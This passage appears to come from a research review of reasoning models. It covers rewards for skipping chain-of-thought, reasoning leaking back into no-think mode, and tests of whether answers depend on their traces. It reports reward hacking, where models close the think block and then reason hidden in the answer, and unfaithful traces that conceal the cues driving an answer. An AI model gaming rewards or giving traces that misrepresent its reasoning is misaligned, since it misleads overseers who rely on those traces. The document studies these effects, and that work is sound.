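The prefill was the most damaging because it makes the model answer first. Across the four models it was used on, accuracy on open questions fell from 83.8% with thinking off to 32.8% with the prefill, counting only the first answer. Some models still reasoned elsewhere in the response. Qwen3-235B once wrote a whole calculation, ending in "= 160", inside the box meant for the answer. In another response it answered "yes", compared the size of a crab with that of a mattress, and corrected itself to "no". On open questions, Qwen3-4B's first answer was right only 18.6% of the time, and it wrote out reasoning after that answer in 98.9% of responses.

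### Why the form of the answer matters

The yes-or-no questions and the maths problems differ in subject as well as form. To separate the two, Lei and colleagues took multiple-choice questions with numerical answers and rewrote them in two other forms. One question gives a rectangle's diagonal, says that its length is twice its width and asks for the area. The yes-or-no version proposes 50 as the answer and asks whether it is correct, while the open version offers no candidates. Qwen3-32B answered all three forms with thinking off:

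| Form of the question | Accuracy | Answer only | Visible reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 78.9% | 62.5% | 36.9% |
| Multiple choice | 77.8% | 10.5% | 87.0% |
| Open answer | 52.6% | 0% | 90.1% |

The form of the question alone made a large difference. Lei and colleagues suggest that checking a proposed answer takes less written work than producing one. A random guess is also right half the time on a yes-or-no question, so the similar accuracy in the first two rows doesn't mean that the model solved the problem equally well in both.

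Even among questions of the same format, the subject affects whether a model writes out steps before answering. On four-option questions with thinking off, Qwen3-32B gave only the answer for 95.5% of humanities questions, compared with 36.4% of science and maths questions. It was also most accurate on science and maths, at 91.3%, so it didn't write out steps only for questions it tended to get wrong.

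## How later training moves the line between thinking and not thinking

Reinforcement learning can make a model think either less or more. A reward that favors short responses can make direct answering the default, even in a model that never had a thinking switch. When a hybrid model is trained in no-think mode and rewarded only for correct answers, it tends to resume reasoning in the text after the empty think block.

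### When skipping the trace pays

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns nothing, and each token costs a small amount $\lambda$. On a given question, the model is right with probability $p_T$ and writes $n_T$ tokens if it thinks. If it skips its trace, the figures are $p_N$ and $n_N$. Skipping earns more on average when the accuracy lost is smaller than the token penalty saved:

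$$p_T - p_N < \lambda\,(n_T - n_N)$$

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptThink*, give a fixed bonus $\delta$ for skipping instead, so the right-hand side becomes $\delta$. Their measurements of DeepSeek's 7B Qwen student show why this matters. The last column applies an invented penalty of 5 percentage points per 1,000 tokens:

| Test | Accuracy with thinking | Accuracy without | Points lost | Tokens saved | Penalty saved |
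|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 85.1% | 2.8 | 399 | 2.0 |
| MATH500 | 90.2% | 80.6% | 9.6 | 2,977 | 14.9 |
| AIME 2024 | 53.5% | 24.2% | 29.3 | 8,377 | 41.9 |

With the token penalty, skipping the reasoning scores higher than reasoning on the two harder tests but not on GSM8K, because hard problems have the longest traces. A developer would want the model to skip on the easier test instead. A fixed bonus of 5 points for skipping makes it score higher only on GSM8K.

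These are averages over whole tests, but the model chooses whether to think on each question. After training with the 5-point bonus, the 7B model skipped its trace on 99.6% of GSM8K questions, 76.6% of MATH500 questions and 6.3% of AIME problems. It skipped so often on MATH500 because many of those questions are easy. Even before training, the model did about as well without thinking as with it on the three easiest of the test's five levels. Across the three tests, training raised accuracy by 2.3 points on average and shortened responses by 40%.

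### Why training can settle on always or never

Many of these methods build on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. The model answers each question several times, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, often divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

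GRPO can only reinforce what the model already does some of the time. The invented model from earlier closes its think block immediately 0.1% of the time. If it answered each question 16 times, about 98% of questions would have a reasoning trace in every response, so training would rarely be able to reinforce skipping, even where skipping earns a higher reward. A model that always skips has the reverse problem, because it produces no traces to reinforce, even on questions where thinking would have helped.

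Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing the first token. Half the training responses start with the closing tag and the other half with a word such as "Alright", and the update corrects for the forced choice. They also compare each response with the original model's accuracy on the same question instead of the group's average. Skipping thinking becomes more likely only if its accuracy plus the bonus exceeds the accuracy of both the thinking responses and the original model. When they tried ordinary GRPO without the forced tokens, the model learned only from thinking responses. Its MATH500 responses shrank to about 3,500 tokens and then grew again, while those of the AdaptThink model fell below 2,000.

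The bonus sets how far the default moves. These are the results for DeepSeek's 1.5B student:

| Bonus | GSM8K traces skipped | MATH500 traces skipped | AIME traces skipped | Average change in accuracy | Average change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.4% | 50.0% | 0.2% | +5.5 points | −32.8% |
| 0.05 | 86.9% | 76.8% | 40.4% | +2.4 points | −53.0% |
| 0.1 | 91.7% | 90.4% | 83.5% | −0.5 points | −64.5% |

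With the largest bonus, the model skipped its trace on most AIME problems and solved 26.7% of them, compared with 34.8% with no bonus. Even without a bonus, it skipped most of its GSM8K traces. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that direct answers may have an inherent advantage on simple questions. But before training, the same model scored 69.8% on GSM8K without thinking and 79.0% with it, so the training probably also improved its direct answers.

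The learned habit of skipping reasoning didn't carry over to every kind of question. On MMLU, whose multiple-choice questions are unlike the maths training data, both models skipped only about 16% of their traces, and neither lost accuracy.

Supervised fine-tuning was much worse at teaching the model when to skip thinking. Zhang and colleagues built a training set from the model's own correct responses, using direct ones wherever skipping did at least as well as thinking. The resulting 1.5B model skipped thinking in 8.8% of its responses on GSM8K but 33.4% on the harder MATH500, and its average accuracy fell by 5.1 points. Each training example shows only one mode, so the model has to infer from the questions alone when skipping is safe.

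In *Thinkless*, Fang, Ma and Wang (2025) found a different cause of collapse. They first trained DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model to begin each response with one of two markers, one for a short answer and one for a long reasoning trace. They then used GRPO to train the model to choose between the markers. The reward was 1 for a correct short answer, slightly less for a correct long one, and −1 for any wrong answer.

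The starting version of GRPO averages the loss over the tokens in each response. The marker that selects a short or long response is a single token, so its weight is 1/501 when 500 tokens follow it and 1/5,001 when 5,000 do. The shorter response therefore has about ten times as much influence on whether the model learns to think. Within 120 updates, fewer than 10 of the roughly 1,000 responses in each batch were long, and the model chose short answers for both easy and hard questions.

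Fang and colleagues conclude that the imbalance caused the collapse. But the imbalance doesn't fully explain the direction of the collapse, because a wrong short answer also pushes its marker down ten times as strongly. They also describe collapse toward long responses as possible.

Their fix gives the marker a fixed weight of 1/1,000, whatever the length of the response. At first, the model chose long responses more often because they were more accurate, but it moved back toward short ones as its short answers improved. When the weight was raised to 0.5, the model learned to choose between them too quickly and could assign a question to long reasoning before it had learned to answer it briefly.

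The finished model used long reasoning on 13% of GSM8K questions. It scored 84.2%, compared with 83.5% for the original model, and used a third as many tokens. On MATH-500 it used long reasoning on about half the problems, and accuracy fell from 86.1% to 81.8%. It used long reasoning on every AIME problem.

A third method, AutoThink, comes from *Learning When to Think* (Tu, Lin and colleagues, 2025). It adds an ellipsis after the opening think tag in the prompt, which gets the model to skip its trace some of the time without forcing the first token. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (Gan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoThink's basic reward as 2 for a correct direct answer and −1 for a wrong one, compared with 1 and 0 for answers after thinking. If $p_N$ is the accuracy of direct answers and $p_T$ the accuracy after thinking, the average reward is $3p_N - 1$ for skipping and $p_T$ for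 thinking. When thinking gives the right answer 90% of the time, skipping earns more reward on average if direct answers are right more than about 63% of the time. This strongly favors never thinking, so AutoThink also balances the rewards across each batch to prevent collapse.

### Responses that skip the block but not the thinking

Both AutoThink and AdaptThink count a response as no-think if its first token is the tag that closes the think block. A model can therefore earn the higher reward for no-think responses by closing the block immediately and then reasoning at length in its answer. Gan and colleagues call this reward hacking, the general term for earning reward in a way the designers didn't intend.

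In one example, an AutoThink model had to work out how long a walk takes, including a stop at a coffee shop. The model closed its thinking block at once, but its answer contained "Wait", "Alternatively" and a second closing tag before it reached the correct result, 204 minutes. On AIME 2024, the supposedly no-think responses from the model produced by AutoThink's first training stage averaged 10,845 tokens, only 9% fewer than its thinking responses.

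As a remedy, Gan and colleagues limit the length of no-think responses. They argue that one limit for all questions works poorly, because a full reasoning trace for an easy question can be shorter than a plain solution to a hard one. Instead, they set each question's limit at twice the average length of the solutions that follow the think block in the model's thinking responses to that question. If those solutions average 400 tokens, a no-think response can use 800, and any longer one earns a reward of −2 even if it is correct.

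Gan and colleagues trained three small models this way. They report that responses used about half as many tokens as before, accuracy rose, and fewer than 10% of no-think responses on any test contained hidden thinking.

Their limit relies on the assumption that the solution after a think block contains no further reasoning. Figures from AdaptThink suggest that this assumption holds better for some models than for others. On questions where the paper's trained models skipped thinking, the original 7B model's solutions after thinking averaged 321 tokens, about the same as its direct answers. The original 1.5B model's solutions after thinking averaged 1,799 tokens, compared with 665 for its direct answers, and 9.5% of these solutions contained words such as "Wait". A limit of twice 1,799 tokens would leave plenty of room for hidden reasoning.

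Rewarding a model for skipping its thinking does not always lead it to hide thinking in the answer. AdaptThink raised the share of the 7B model's direct answers containing words that suggest this hidden thinking from 0.9% to 4.2%, but left the 1.5B model's share at about 8%.

### How thinking returns in no-think mode

Reasoning can also grow after an empty think block when nothing rewards the model for skipping its trace. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained three Qwen3 models with GRPO in no-think mode. (This is a different team from the Zhu and colleagues who studied QwQ-32B.) The reward depended only on the final answer. They tested the models on 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, with these results for Qwen3-8B:

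| | No-think, before training | No-think, after training | Thinking on, before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 17% | 43% | 74% |
| Tokens per response | 2,700 | 7,200 | 16,000–18,000 |
| Reflection words per response | 1.3 | 13.0 | 120–130 |

The ranges in the last column cover all three models. The 4B and 1.7B models changed in the same way but by less. None of the three produced output nearly as long as in its thinking mode.

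Zhu and colleagues also used the original model to measure how much a response resembles thinking. They compared the probability the model assigns to the response after an open think block with the probability it assigns to the same response after an empty one. By this measure, the trained 8B model's responses were more like thinking than the original's no-think responses in 94% of pairwise comparisons.

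The model's internal state moved too. Each layer of the network reads a list of numbers for every token, adds to it and passes it on, and researchers call this running list the residual stream. Zhu and colleagues had the original model read the same responses after each kind of prompt and averaged the difference in the residual stream. Since the text was identical, this difference, $\mathbf{v}$, reflects only the mode. If training changes the average no-think state by $\boldsymbol{\delta}$, the shift toward thinking is

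$$\alpha = \frac{\boldsymbol{\delta}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert^2}$$

which is 0 for the original no-think mode and 1 for a shift as large as the full difference between the modes. Training moved the 8B model to 0.56, the 4B model to 0.40 and the 1.7B model to 0.21. It also moved the 8B model about as far in directions unrelated to $\mathbf{v}$.

A model that had learned entirely new methods might also write more and check its work more often. Zhu and colleagues intervened on the 8B model in three places to test whether the gain came from the existing thinking mode.

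Zhu and colleagues did the reverse of merging: without further training, they multiplied the change that training had made to the model's weights by more than 1. When they tripled this change, accuracy in no-think mode reached 72%, just below the original thinking mode's 74%. No multiple they tried raised accuracy above 74%, and larger ones made the model worse.

The enlarged update also made the model write closing think tags, though the prompt had already closed the thinking block and the reward never depended on the tag. The original model wrote none in 1,260 no-think responses, but when the update was tripled, 51% of responses contained one. Across all the enlarged updates, the tag typically appeared 91% of the way through the response, compared with 92% in thinking mode. It is hard to see why a newly learned method would end with a tag there, so this is strong evidence that the old thinking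 mode had returned.

Zhu and colleagues picked the eight directions in each layer's 4,096-dimensional residual stream that best separate the two modes in the original model. While the trained model generated its answers, they ran the original model on the same tokens. At every layer but the last, they replaced the trained model's values along those eight directions with the original's and left everything else unchanged. They also put the trained model's values into the original model.

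For this test, they drew new responses from both models. The original scored 18.9% and the trained model 41.1%, a gain of 22.2 points:

| Directions exchanged | Share of gain removed from the trained model | Share of gain given to the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Eight that separate the modes | 75% | 50% |
| Eight with the most variation in no-think mode | 22% | 25% |
| Eight at random | −3% | 10% |

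Restoring the eight mode directions to their original values shortened responses from 7,000 to 4,200 tokens. It also removed 30 of the 40 additional correct answers. Each condition had only 180 responses, so the percentages are less precise than they look, but restoring the directions removed far more of the gain than either control did.

An attention head is a part of a layer that brings in information from earlier tokens, dividing its attention among them. The empty think block can affect the rest of the response only through these heads. In each original model, about 90% of the heads give the block less than 1% of their attention, while five to seven heads give it at least 10%.

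Zhu and colleagues stopped the 5% of heads that attend most to the block from reading it. This moved the original 8B model's internal state 78% of the way toward thinking mode, compared with 3% when they did the same to randomly chosen heads. A small share of the heads is therefore mostly responsible for keeping the model in no-think mode.

Training acts through some of the same heads. One of them gives a quarter of its attention to the empty block. When the researchers replaced that head's output in the original 8B model with its output from the trained version, the swap alone produced 44% of the shift toward thinking. The effects of different heads overlap, so their percentages don't add up to 100%. The template still puts the empty block in the prompt, but training changes what these heads pass on. These tests measured internal states on prewritten text, so they don't show how much of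 the gain in accuracy depends on the heads.

### Why the reward favors thinking

The reward in these experiments depends only on the answer, but responses that resemble thinking are more often right. Zhu and colleagues sampled 20 responses to each of 256 training questions from the original 8B model and divided the responses into groups of five, as in training. Within a group, correct responses ranked an average of 3 percentile points higher than wrong ones on resemblance to thinking.

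GRPO also gives more weight to success on hard questions. With a reward of +1 or −1 and groups of five responses, a correct response has an advantage of 1.79 if it is the only correct one in its group, and 0.45 if four are correct. The responses that were the only correct ones in their groups also most resembled thinking.

These differences are small, but training applies them repeatedly. Zhu and colleagues calculated that one update based on these responses would move the model's state 0.0075 toward thinking. When they shuffled the advantages within each group, the movement was −0.0022, so the shift depends on which responses earn the reward. About 75 steps of 0.0075 would add up to the full 0.56, and the actual run made more than 250 updates.

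### Measuring the share of the gain

Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, measured how much of a gain in no-think mode depends on thinking. They trained three hybrid models, two Qwen3 models and MiniCPM4.1-8B, in no-think mode with three methods: GRPO, supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces, and self-distillation, in which the model learns from a frozen copy of itself. They tested the models on 120 competition maths problems, with 16 attempts at each.

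The leakage direction is the average residual stream in thinking mode minus the average in no-think mode, measured at layer 20 of the original model. Training Qwen3-8B with GRPO reduced the distance between the two modes along this direction by more than half, almost entirely because the no-think state moved toward the thinking state.

Liu and Honavar steered the untrained models toward thinking by adding the leakage direction to the residual stream during generation. The best setting produced 92–110% of the accuracy gain from the best training run. Steering raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 17.8% to 45.1%, compared with 47.2% after GRPO.

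This doesn't show that leakage accounts for the whole gain, because steering moved the model much further than training had. Steering worked best on Qwen3-8B at twice the distance between the modes, whereas GRPO had moved the model roughly two thirds of the distance between them. Steering the untrained model by the same amount as GRPO raised accuracy by 9.5 points, about a third of what training had added.

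Counter-steering tests the trained model instead. Liu and Honavar measured how far each model had moved along the leakage direction and subtracted exactly that much as it wrote. The leakage ratio is the share of the gain that this removes:

$$\text{leakage ratio} = \frac{\text{trained accuracy} - \text{counter-steered accuracy}}{\text{trained accuracy} - \text{original accuracy}}$$

For Qwen3-8B after 500 steps of GRPO, this is (47.2 − 34.9) / (47.2 − 17.8), or 42%. The table lists the nine checkpoints that had both improved and moved clearly toward thinking:

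| Model | Training | Original | Trained | Counter-steered | Leakage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO, 500 steps | 17.8% | 47.2% | 34.9% | 42% |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO, 200 steps | 17.8% | 44.7% | 31.5% | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | Supervised, 50 steps | 17.8% | 41.7% | 26.7% | 63% |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-distillation, 25 steps | 17.8% | 33.1% | 21.0% | 79% |
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO, 450 steps | 16.0% | 44.5% | 31.2% | 47% |
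| Qwen3-4B | GRPO, 200 steps | 16.0% | 41.4% | 28.4% | 51% |
| Qwen3-4B | Supervised, 75 steps | 16.0% | 40.8% | 26.1% | 59% |
| MiniCPM4.1-8B | GRPO, 500 steps | 18.0% | 43.6% | 30.4% | 52% |
| MiniCPM4.1-8B | GRPO, 200 steps | 18.0% | 30.4% | 24.3% | 49% |

The 79% ratio is less reliable than the other eight, which lie between 42% and 63%. Counter-steering its checkpoint raised the share of responses stuck in repetition from 4.8% to 28.2%, so some of the lost accuracy may come from damage to the model's writing.

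### Supervised training drifts further

At equal accuracy on the Qwen models, supervised fine-tuning moved the no-think state more than twice as far toward thinking as GRPO did. This is unsurprising because the supervised examples put another model's reasoning traces where the no-think answer should go. Supervised fine-tuning produced the full shift by the first checkpoint, after 25 steps, while GRPO moved the models gradually.

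The factor of two comes from an effect size, which divides the average movement by how much that movement varies between problems. The actual distances seem to differ less. Judging by the steering results for Qwen3-8B, the supervised checkpoint in the table had moved about 90% of the distance between the modes, and the 200-step GRPO checkpoint about 65%.

On MiniCPM4.1-8B, however, the same traces made most supervised and self-distilled checkpoints less accurate and moved them away from thinking. Liu and Honavar blame a mismatch in style. Words such as "wait" and "maybe" are common in the traces and in Qwen3's thinking, while MiniCPM tends to use words such as "since" and "suppose". Only GRPO, which trains on the model's own responses, worked on all three models.

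### What the interventions prove and what they leave open

Together, the two studies show that much of the gain in no-think mode depends on internal states that the original model already used for thinking. Random damage does not explain the losses well. In two MiniCPM checkpoints that had moved away from thinking, counter-steering back toward it raised accuracy by 1.7 points each.

Liu and Honavar also tried counter-steering along a direction based on the clean solutions that follow a think block. Accuracy hardly changed, but training had barely moved the Qwen models' state in that direction, which left almost nothing to subtract. The test is more convincing for MiniCPM, where the subtraction was about half as large as the one along the leakage direction and accuracy rose slightly, from 43.6% to 45.1%.

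A model can depend on a thinking state without reusing old skills. If training taught it a new way to check its work, that skill might use the same directions in the residual stream, and removing them would disable it too. Steering models that haven't had this training helps separate the two possibilities, because those models improve greatly without learning anything new.

The leakage ratio could also be too high or too low. Counter-steering an untrained Qwen3-8B by the full distance between the modes lowers its accuracy from 17.8% to 11.1%, even though it has no gain from training to remove. Some of the loss in trained models may therefore come from counter-steering itself, which would make the ratio too high. The ratio could be too low because a single direction at one layer can miss leakage that takes another form. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, exchanging one direction removed 22%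 of the gain and exchanging eight removed 75%.

The gain that remains after counter-steering is therefore hard to interpret. For Qwen3-8B after 500 steps of GRPO, 17.1 of the 29.4 points remain. They could come from better direct answers, more efficient reasoning or leakage that the chosen direction doesn't capture. Removing the entire average change at layer 20, including the part unrelated to the leakage direction, still leaves 14.7 points. Given this uncertainty, Liu and Honavar don't count the remaining gain as new ability.

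Neither study found a no-think model that beat the original's thinking mode. The 500-step GRPO model came closest, reaching 55.3% when Liu and Honavar also steered it toward thinking, compared with 55.7% for the original with thinking on.

The training may still be useful. Without steering, that GRPO model scored 47.2% with about 9,300 tokens per response, while the original scored 55.7% with about 17,800. A user might accept the lower accuracy in exchange for shorter responses, even though they are still more than twice as long as the original no-think answers. Liu and Honavar recommend comparing such models with the original thinking mode at several token limits, which would show whether training made the existing reasoning more efficient or raised the best accuracy the model can reach.

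## Whether the answer depends on the reasoning that remains

A fine-tuned model that still writes reasoning traces may not be using them. When it writes its answer, it can read the question as well as the trace, so it can take the answer straight from the question. Write $x$ for the question, $r$ for the trace and $a$ for the answer. The trace has no bearing on the answer if swapping in any other trace $r'$ leaves the probabilities unchanged:

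$$p(a \mid x, r) = p(a \mid x, r')$$

Ordinary training doesn't require the answer to depend on the reasoning before it. The loss on the answer tokens falls when the model gives the correct answer a higher probability, whether the model used the reasoning or only the question. Reinforcement learning that checks only the final answer doesn't require it either.

*The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) reports that models trained on traces learned a shortcut to the answer before they learned to follow the trace. For a while partway through training, they gave correct answers after wrong or contradictory steps. According to the paper, a model can remain at this stage if training stops too soon.

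### The tests from 2023

Most tests of whether a model uses its trace go back to two studies from 2023. Miles Turpin and colleagues put misleading cues in the prompt and found traces that didn't mention the cues even though they had swayed the answers. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues checked whether the answer changed when they cut the trace short, inserted a mistake, reworded the opening or replaced the whole trace with dots.

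In one of their examples, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so the correct answer is 7.2%. The researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning trace. The model continued from the altered trace and calculated 6%, which was not among the options. It then chose 4.67% instead of 7.2%, so its answer depended on the trace.

The answer did not always depend on the reasoning trace. Across eight sets of multiple-choice questions, the trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems and less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. How much the answers depended on the trace was also a poor indicator of how much the trace improved accuracy. On a set of logic questions, the trace raised accuracy by only one point, yet the answers depended on it more than on any other set except algebra.

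Lanham and colleagues call a trace faithful if it accurately represents the process that produced the answer. Each of their tests can rule out one way a trace could be unfaithful, but passing them all would not prove that it is faithful.

### Taking the trace away

Li and Debnath ran several of these tests on fine-tuned Qwen and Gemma models from the earlier version of their study, which used harder maths problems. They have not repeated the tests on their final models, so the results show general patterns and don't describe the exact models in their accuracy tables.

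To suppress the trace, they forced the think block closed and required a direct answer. Accuracy changed by this many points:

| Model and training | Maths | Bank messages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, teacher traces | −45.9 | −1.2 |
| Qwen, mask and anchor | −51.9 | −6.6 |
| Qwen, mask alone | +2.1 | −0.2 |
| Qwen, answers alone | +0.8 | +2.6 |
| Gemma, teacher traces | −48.6 | +0.3 |

The models trained on teacher traces needed their reasoning for maths but not for the bank messages. The Qwen model trained only on answers had no trace to remove, so its changes of 0.8 and 2.6 points give a rough idea of the noise in these scores.

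Suppressing reasoning can also hurt a model by putting it in an unfamiliar situation, as when the untuned Qwen model refused to answer the maths problems. The 6.6 points that Qwen lost on the bank messages after training with the mask and anchor could have a similar cause, since the untuned model lost about as much.

A longer response also gives the model more computation, whatever the words are. To check whether this explained the benefit, Li and Debnath replaced each trace with meaningless filler of the same length. Qwen trained on teacher traces scored 24.7% on maths with filler, compared with 30.3% with no trace and about 76% with its own trace. The benefit therefore came from the content of the trace. Lanham and colleagues had also found no gain from filler. Some models can learn to use filler for computation, but only with special training that these models did not have.

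The filler may have lowered the score because long runs of it are unlike anything in the training data. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces the whole trace with a single ellipsis, citing evidence that filler without repetition gives more reliable measurements.

Li and Debnath also cut traces short and asked for an answer. The first quarter of the trace brought about 95% of the gain in accuracy, and the remaining three quarters added two or three points. Li and Debnath don't explain this result. The model could be reaching its answer early and spending the rest of the trace checking it. The later steps could also be changing many answers, but correcting about as many as they make wrong. The test can't distinguish these cases because it measured accuracy, not whether individual answers changed.

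### Corrupting a step

For the corruption test, Li and Debnath put an error into a decisive step of the model's own trace, let the model continue, and checked whether the answer followed the error. The changes in accuracy are in points:

| Model and training | Maths: follows error | Maths: accuracy | Bank messages: follows error | Bank messages: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untuned | 45.0% | −33.0 | 1.0% | 0.0 |
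| Qwen, teacher traces | 16.9% | −6.5 | 16.0% | −12.7 |
| Qwen, lowest-perplexity teacher traces | 18.3% | −8.1 | 14.3% | −9.3 |
| Qwen, mask and anchor | 47.8% | −36.0 | 0.3% | −0.7 |
| Qwen, mask alone | no traces | – | 30.7% | −16.7 |
| Gemma, untuned | 54.3% | −15.7 | 1.3% | 0.0 |
| Gemma, teacher traces | 33.3% | −2.6 | 22.5% | −19.9 |
| Gemma, lowest-perplexity teacher traces | 31.6% | −2.6 | 21.1% | −19.5 |

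The untuned models' answers depended on their reasoning traces for maths but almost never for the bank messages, although the models wrote fluent reasoning for both. A result on one kind of task is therefore weak evidence about another, even for the same weights.

Models trained on teacher traces followed the error 14–33% of the time on both tasks. Li and Debnath conclude that these models ignore a corrupted step in at least two thirds of their answers. But Qwen must have been using the rest of its trace in maths, because it lost 46 points when the trace was removed and only 6.5 when one step was wrong. It may have corrected the error, or earlier steps may already have determined the answer. A low follow rate is evidence of an unused trace only if removing the trace also does little harm.

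On the bank messages, the same models answered just as well without a trace, but a corrupted trace lowered their scores by 9 to 20 points.

The follow rates are more useful for comparing models than as shares of all answers. The untuned Gemma model got 69.0% of the maths problems right after corruption and reportedly followed the error 54.3% of the time, a total of 123%. An answer that follows an error should be wrong, so the two figures probably cover different sets of responses. Li and Debnath don't explain the difference.

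### Why an echo trace passes the corruption test

The model trained with the mask alone had the highest follow rate on the bank messages, and its traces were nearly all echoes. Suppose its think block contains only the label unable_to_verify_identity. A tester can corrupt this trace only by changing the label, perhaps to lost_or_stolen_phone. If the model then copies the changed label into its answer, the test counts this as following the error.

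If the model copies the label with probability $c$ and otherwise works from the question again, its follow rate is $c$, however it chose the first label. The test detects whether text in the trace affects the answer, and copying alone can produce that effect. On this simple account, the measured rate of 30.7% also means that the model returned to the question about 70% of the time, even with a different label in the trace.

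Suppressing the echo, by contrast, lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. That still isn't enough to identify an echo, because models trained on teacher traces also lost almost nothing on the bank messages and sometimes followed errors. Unlike the echo, their traces contained steps, so a tester has to compare the trace with the answer before interpreting the other results.

### Correct reasoning and used reasoning

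The audit by Twist and colleagues tested whether Qwen3-8B's reasoning traces were correct, not whether its answers depended on them. GPT-5-mini judged each step from the problem and the earlier steps, without seeing the final answer, so the answer couldn't bias its judgment. The traces were correct about as often after chemistry training as before, with the share judged incorrect rising only from 2% to 5%.

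This is good evidence that the surviving traces contained sound mathematics but, as Twist and colleagues point out, not that the model used them. Qwen3-8B usually answered GSM8K problems correctly even when it left its think block empty, so it may not have needed the traces it still wrote. Suppressing and corrupting those traces would show whether it needed them.

A wrong trace can also be useful. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on artificial word problems in which a program can check every step. Even with training only on correct traces, 31.6% of the correct answers to the hardest problems came with an invalid trace. More than half of these invalid traces had correct syntax and arithmetic but used the wrong quantities.

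The team then shuffled tokens in the training traces. After light shuffling, no trace passed the checks, yet the model trained on them solved 83.9% of problems with 20 operations, compared with 83.3% for the model trained on clean traces. With heavier shuffling, accuracy fell to 43.5%. The lightly shuffled traces apparently kept enough information to help.

Other models were trained on traces taken from unrelated problems. They still solved nearly every problem with up to four operations, but only about 20% of those with fifteen, where always answering zero would score about 15%. Their traces couldn't contain the solution, so they must have solved the short problems without writing out the steps. Fine-tuned models show a similar pattern: they can often answer easy questions correctly without a trace, but rarely hard ones.

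### Dependence after fine-tuning

In *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2025) compared Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 before and after fine-tuning them on medical questions, common-sense questions or GSM8K. Only the GSM8K examples included reasoning steps. They then asked each model to reason step by step, took the last 25–75% of its trace, and deleted it, reworded it or replaced it with filler.

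After training on the medical or common-sense answers, Llama more often gave the same answer when its reasoning trace ended early, so its answers depended less on the later steps. The GPT models changed little. GPT-4 already tended to keep its answer when the trace ended early, so there was less room for that dependence to fall.

One of the printed examples suggests a reason for Llama's change. When asked about a patient with a painful eye, the original model worked through the symptoms in six steps. After fine-tuning on common-sense questions, it wrote ten steps that mostly repeated that the patient had pain and blurry vision. Cutting such a trace short removes no information. An echo test would also miss this trace, because the trace repeats the question rather than the answer.

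Lobo and colleagues suggest that datasets needing little reasoning do the most damage. Their comparison can't isolate this effect, because the GSM8K run for Llama used examples with reasoning steps and a learning rate 20 times lower than the medical run. They tested ordinary chat models prompted to reason, so the result may not apply to models with a think block.

Distillation seems to have the opposite effect. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) asked models for an answer before and after the trace, mainly on common-sense and analytical questions. DeepSeek's distilled models changed their answer 65% of the time, compared with 25% for instruction-tuned models and 24% for reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning. The distilled models were also less certain at the start, which left more room for the trace to change the answer. Li and Debnath's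 results are consistent with this, since only their models trained on teacher traces used genuine steps on both tasks.

A trace can influence a model's answer and still misdescribe why the model gave it. In some distilled models, Lewis-Lim and colleagues found traces that gradually led to the answer suggested by a misleading cue but never acknowledged the cue.

Reinforcement learning can also weaken the link between the reasoning trace and the answer. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) found that when models that take both images and text were rewarded for correct answers, their reasoning often became less consistent with those answers as training went on. Rewarding correct answers only when the reasoning supported them helped keep the two consistent.

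### Making answers pass through the trace

*On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) reports an early attempt to train for faithfulness. Fine-tuning could raise measured faithfulness on a set of questions about common misconceptions, but accuracy fell by about 20%.

Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, removed the shortcut directly. Their model reads the question and writes a trace, then has to answer from the trace alone. The reward compares the trained model with the original one, marked with a prime:

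$$R = \ln p_\theta(a \mid r) - \ln p'(a \mid r')$$

Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 19.6% to 57.1%, compared with 63.3% for a version that could still see the question. Hiding the question lowered accuracy by three to four points on average across five sets of questions. Damaging the trace also lowered the probability of the right answer more than it did in the ordinary version.

An echo trace would satisfy this rule, because a trace containing only the answer is enough to predict it. Viteri and colleagues argue that on hard problems the model can't work out the answer before it writes the steps. That is reasonable for long calculations, but it doesn't rule out echo traces on a task like the bank messages, where the model can choose a label immediately.

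Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, divide the problem into three requirements. A trace is sufficient if it leaves little uncertainty about the answer, complete if the question adds almost nothing once the trace is known, and necessary if changing it changes the answer. With capital letters for the varying question, trace and answer, the first two are

$$H(A \mid R) \text{ is low}, \qquad I(X; A \mid R) \approx 0$$

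where $H$ measures uncertainty and $I$ measures shared information. Necessity has no such formula because it requires an intervention.

They tried four changes to reinforcement learning. All four leave the model's responses and rewards alone and alter only the weight update:

| Method | What changes during the update |
|---|---|
| Update mask | Answer tokens can't attend to the question |
| Gradient mask | Answer tokens can attend to the question, but training doesn't strengthen that connection |
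| CoT Gradient | Only positions in the trace contribute directly to the weight changes |
| FACT | The software disturbs the internal representation of the question, and the model learns to cope |

The simplest task was arithmetic with a hint that was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary training, a 1B Gemma model learned to follow the hint but rarely mentioned it. All four methods made the hint appear in the trace much more often. The researchers also changed the hint in either the question or the trace and compared the effects on the answer. Ordinary training made the question increasingly influential, while the first three methods kept the trace at least about as influential.

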